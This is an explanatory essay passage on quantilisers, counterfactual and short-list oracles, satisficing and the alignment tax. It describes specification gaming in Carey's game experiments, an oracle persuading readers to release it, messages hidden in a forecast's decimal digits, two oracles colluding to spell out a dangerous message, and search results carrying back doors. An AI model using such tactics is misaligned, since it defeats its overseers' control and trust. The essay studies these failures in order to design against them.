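MIRI gives the example of a system that reduces cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. Hardly any doctor would propose this, so a quantiliser based on doctors' proposals would rarely choose it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten one. The apple is very likely to be good, although nobody has inspected it.

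A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses this trade-off by splitting an output's true value into its score and a part the score leaves out. If the omitted part never raises true value, and lowers it by k points on average across the base distribution, the quantiliser's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose the dispatcher's plans have scores spread evenly between 60 and 90, and the omitted part lowers their true value by 0.15 points on average.

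| q | Average score | Largest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the dispatcher) | 75 | 0.15 | 74.85 |
| 0.1 | 88.5 | 1.5 | 87 |
| 0.01 | 89.85 | 15 | 74.85 |
| 0.001 | About 90 | 150 | About −60 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1, which scores 1.5 points below the dispatcher's best plan. Taylor proved that no other method offers a better guarantee. A method that makes some output more than 1/q times as common as in the base distribution could do worse if all the hidden harm lay in that output. Among methods that respect this limit, the quantiliser has the highest average score because it puts as much probability as the limit allows on the highest-scoring outputs.

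The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be a large benefit. For example, the dispatcher might occasionally notice a dangerous junction and send the vans the long way round. Such plans score badly, so a quantiliser would discard them. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If costs are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, never from anything in between.

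Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple games, using recordings of human players as the base distribution. In each game, he scored the systems on something other than what he wanted them to do. In one, a car earned points for being far to the right, and a system trained to maximise points sat on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In another, a simulated walker earned points for leaning forward, so it leaned and fell over. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

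By Carey's intended measure, the quantilisers beat the maximising systems in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only with the walker, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that his quantilisers were networks trained on a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the quantiliser in the proof. The games show that a quantiliser can avoid a maximiser's tricks, but a developer can't use results from small 2019 networks to estimate how much performance a current language model would lose.

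### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound that limits how often a quantiliser returns harmful plans also limits how often it returns very good ones. If the dispatcher would write a brilliant plan once in a trillion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 returns it at most once in ten billion. To return it half the time, q would have to be no more than two in a trillion. The bound would then let harmful plans become 500 billion times as common as in the base distribution, so if one in a million plans in that distribution were harmful, the bound would no longer rule anything out.

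The base distribution also has to be safe, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy one would come from. If the firm trains a network to imitate the dispatcher, the guarantee depends on the network's rate of harm, which may be higher than the dispatcher's. Seeing no harm in 1,000 of the network's plans would show only that its rate is probably below 0.3%. Multiplying that limit by 100 gives a guarantee that permits harm in up to 30% of cases. The firm would have to watch about three million plans without seeing harm to be similarly confident that the rate is below one in a million.

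People may also change their behaviour when someone starts to select from it. In the discussion under *When to use quantilization*, a commenter imagines schools that reward teachers for their pupils' test scores and suggests that a pass mark would give good teachers less reason to teach to the test. The reply is that a quantiliser's guarantee needs a limit on how much false performance the base distribution contains, and there may be no such limit if every teacher exploits the test as much as they can. Similarly, dispatchers who learn that the firm picks plans by the ledger figure might start adding notes like Plan C's.

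Repeated use weakens the protection too. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per plan adds up to about 14% over 1,500 plans, compared with 0.15% for the dispatcher. The risk grows much faster if a quantiliser chooses the steps of one long plan separately. Suppose a disaster requires five particular steps in a row, and the dispatcher has a one in ten chance of taking each, so it takes all five once in 100,000 times. If each step is in the top 10% by score, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could take all five every time.

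Drawing whole five-step plans from the top 10% would restore the bound, so the disaster would happen at most once in 10,000 times. This works only if good plans are common enough as wholes. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps, assuming that costs are independent, and gives an efficient way to calculate what the system should do.

Language-model developers already do something similar when they generate several answers and keep the best. With N answers, no output is more than N times as likely as it would be with one, so choosing the best of 100 has the same bound as q = 0.01. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that developers also commonly penalise a model in training for drifting from its original version.

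But that penalty limits only the average drift, meaning the average logarithm of how much more common each output has become. For a quantiliser with q = 0.01, this average is about 4.6. A different system with the same average could produce an output that was originally one in a million about 38% of the time, while the quantiliser would produce it at most 0.01% of the time.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

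An oracle only answers questions, but it can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a very bad case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. They plan for this case because a design that is safe in it should also be safe in easier ones.

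A *counterfactual oracle* gives its answers to a machine that hides a small share of them at random, say 1%. Nobody ever reads a hidden answer. Instead, an automatic system later compares it with the actual outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

This prevents the reader from affecting the score. An answer that persuades someone to release the oracle earns nothing, because the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads it. The oracle can earn more only by being accurate when nobody reads the answer. Since it can't predict which answers the machine will hide, it does best to answer every question as if nobody will read the reply.

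Suppose such an oracle forecasts the bank run. When the machine hides the forecast, the chance of a run stays at 10%, so a forecast of 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.09, while a forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.9. The oracle therefore answers 0.1, as the forecaster trained only on old records does, and this answer is also too low once customers have read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network's published prediction was 6. For the published prediction to come true, it would have had to be 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

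The design suits questions about what will happen if nobody acts on the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this is what people want from a warning, since they hope to prevent the event. The design is less suited to questions such as whether a medical treatment works. People would have to test the treatment even when they never saw the oracle's answer, so that the automatic system had a result to check.

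The oracle also learns only from hidden answers. If the machine hides 1% of all answers, the oracle learns from one answer in 100 on average. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves people with fewer to read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every answer. The variant's safety presumably depends on how well the designers build that model.

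In the original design, an answer could still act on the world in two ways. The automatic system reads hidden answers, so an answer that corrupts it could earn a high reward. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer may depend on how they will use the second oracle's reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask the question again after an answer is hidden.

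A single number leaves the oracle very little free choice, because the scoring rule has only one best answer. The last digits of a long decimal could still carry a message with almost no loss of accuracy, which matters under the stronger form of the assumption. Rounding the forecast to a whole percentage removes that channel.

### An oracle that picks from a short list

The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can write. The designers prepare a list of permitted answers and check that none of them could lead to the oracle's release. The oracle picks one, people act on it, and the oracle gets its reward when the result is known. This prevents the oracle from writing persuasive text. If the delivery firm prepares eight plans and the search may reply only with a number from 1 to 8, it cannot write Plan C's note.

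The choice of answer can still affect the score. Suppose the question is which of three companies' share prices will rise most next week. If nobody names a company, A will rise by 5%, B by 4% and C by 1%. Naming a company makes people buy its shares, which adds half a percentage point to A or B but ten points to C, because C is small. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward that runs evenly from 1 for the top company to 0 for the bottom one.

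| Company named | Its rise | Its rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5% | First | 1 |
| B | 4.5% | Second | 0.5 |
| C | 11% | First | 1 |

A and C tie, so the oracle may name C and make its own prediction come true. Without C on the list, A would be the only best answer, just as it would be if nobody read the reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this safer kind of question *top answer preserving*. They also suggest ways to ask about things that are hard to measure, such as which research project on a list is most promising. People could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if they judge this subjectively.

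The list protects people only if the oracle maximises its reward for one answer at a time. Suppose messages of up to five bits are safe, but choosing among a question's 1,024 possible answers takes ten bits. Two oracles could each supply half. If people can't check the first half before they get the second, the oracles might together write a dangerous message that neither could write alone. A single oracle that maximises its total reward over many questions could do the same.

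A short list is particularly useful under the stronger form of the assumption. If people would accept every item on it, a hostile choice can do only limited damage. Designers can also use a list that nobody has inspected. Suppose the dispatcher writes 100 plans in the ordinary way and an untrusted search picks one. If one in a million of the dispatcher's plans is harmful, the chance that the list contains any harmful plan is at most 1 in 10,000. So the quantiliser's bound holds even if the search always picks the worst plan on the list.

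### Why "good enough" isn't enough

A simpler idea, called *satisficing*, is to tell the search to stop once it has an acceptable answer. If the delivery firm accepts any ledger figure of at least 85, Plan A qualifies with 90, but so do Plan B with 120 and Plan C with 130. The instruction doesn't favour the honest plan. Under the stronger form of the assumption, the worst acceptable plan is at least as bad as the worst plan a maximiser could return, because every top-scoring plan still qualifies and many others do too.

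In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might become a maximiser, since that is often an easy way to reach its target. A commenter gave the example of Sally, who is content with an average of nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes through to another round, where she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. If she remains a satisficer, she will take the nine and average 8.5, which is below her target. She can average exactly nine by first becoming a maximiser, because she will then refuse the nine and get ten.

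Others replied that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she can commit to a whole strategy before the toss. That is true, but she would commit to the maximiser's strategy. Another commenter proposed capping the value of each outcome so that no more than nine paperclips ever count. This stops her from accepting a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, but a system that maximises the capped value could still go to great lengths to make sure it really had nine.

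A satisficer that starts from ordinary plans and stops at the first good one may be quite safe in practice. Its safety comes from the order in which it considers plans, which the definition of satisficing doesn't specify. A quantiliser specifies this through its base distribution. MIRI notes that building a maximiser can be an effective way to satisfice but needn't be an effective way to quantilise, because ordinary sources of plans may hardly ever propose building one.

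A carelessly chosen base distribution loses this advantage. Turner's theorems in *Parametrically retargetable decision makers tend to seek power* apply to satisficers and to quantilisers whose base distribution gives every plan the same weight. He explains that the results depend on how easily a change of goal redirects a system, and don't require it to find the best plan. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and recommends designs with no function to maximise, partly because its authors doubt that any such function could make a very capable system behave morally.

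### When a competitor skips the precautions

A developer who limits a search may lose to one who doesn't. *Alignment tax* describes a range for how much performance developers might have to give up to make a system safe. If they give up none, nobody has a reason to leave the system unsafe. If they have to give up all of it, the choice is between an unsafe system and no system. Christiano distinguishes two responses, persuading developers to accept the loss and finding methods that reduce it.

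For many ordinary tasks, limiting selection reduces performance less than one might expect. If scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the best of 100 random outputs is about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of a million is about 4.9, so choosing from 10,000 times as many outputs only about doubles the gain. If the delivery firm's quantiliser scores 88.5 and a competitor's maximiser scores 90, the firm may lose a few customers. But if one large contract goes to whichever firm scores higher, the firm loses the whole contract over the same small difference.

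Christiano wants the overhead to stay small, as in his benchmark for Opt. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he asks for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable, and says that most research programmes are very unlikely to produce them. He would rather have people argue against these strict requirements than quietly accept milder ones. Quantilisers have a serious weakness by his standard, because a quantiliser with a fixed q and base distribution soon gets about as good as it can, while a maximiser can keep finding better answers as computers improve.

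That makes quantilisers a poor general answer to competition, but they can still be useful. For instance, a hospital that schedules its own operating theatres may gain a lot from a system that reliably does as well as the hospital's best planner, even if an unlimited search could do slightly better.

### When most successful plans are dangerous

Random choice helps only if most of the better answers are safe. Rob Bensinger argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that this condition fails for very ambitious goals, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. He thinks that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would succeed, favouring shorter ones, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

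He reasons that the task is so hard that a successful plan would usually involve gaining a lot of knowledge and technological power. Plans are also more likely to succeed if they involve collecting as many resources as possible and removing potential threats, and people are both. The danger would therefore come from the task, even if the search had no hostile purpose.

A quantiliser can use human engineers' plans as its base distribution instead of all possible plans. Suppose these plans succeed with probability s and do serious harm with probability r. If every successful plan scores above every failure, setting q = s makes success certain and keeps the chance of serious harm to at most r/s. If one in 20 of the dispatcher's plans meets a demanding delivery target and one in a million is harmful, that limit is 1 in 50,000. But if only one engineering plan in a billion would produce a brain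 emulation and one in a million is harmful, r/s is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

An empty guarantee doesn't show that the successful plans are dangerous. Bensinger's claim about them is a forecast, and it depends partly on what people count as a plan and how they weight the possibilities. But a designer without better information can't rely on random choice to make a successful plan safe. Dividing the project into smaller tasks that engineers already do fairly well would raise s for each task, though someone would still have to check that the results were safe together.

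### When the weaker form is enough

Designers can avoid most of these drawbacks when every answer that deserves the top score is acceptable. The van problem has only one best answer, so the search can't choose among equally good ones. AlphaEvolve's grid puzzle may have many arrangements of 112 points, but a mathematician who only wants to know whether 112 is possible can accept any of them. In both cases, designers only need to check the answer with a reliable program and make sure nothing outside that program can change the score.

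Ties matter much more when the output is software. Two programs might pass the same tests at the same speed even if one contains a back door that lets an intruder in. They would still tie even if the tests reported every result correctly. The weaker form is therefore enough only if the tests also detect back doors, or if the developer has good reason to think that the search doesn't favour programs with back doors. A developer can read the code that breaks ties in a simple search that returns the first program it finds, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a trained system.

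Whether a mathematical proof found by the search is safe depends on how people use it. A proof-checking program can confirm that each step is valid, and under the weaker form mathematicians can then safely read the proof, because its effect on them played no part in its selection. Under the stronger form, the search might have picked a valid proof whose wording influences its readers. A cautious user could have the checker report only whether the proof is valid, but would then learn that the theorem is true without learning why.
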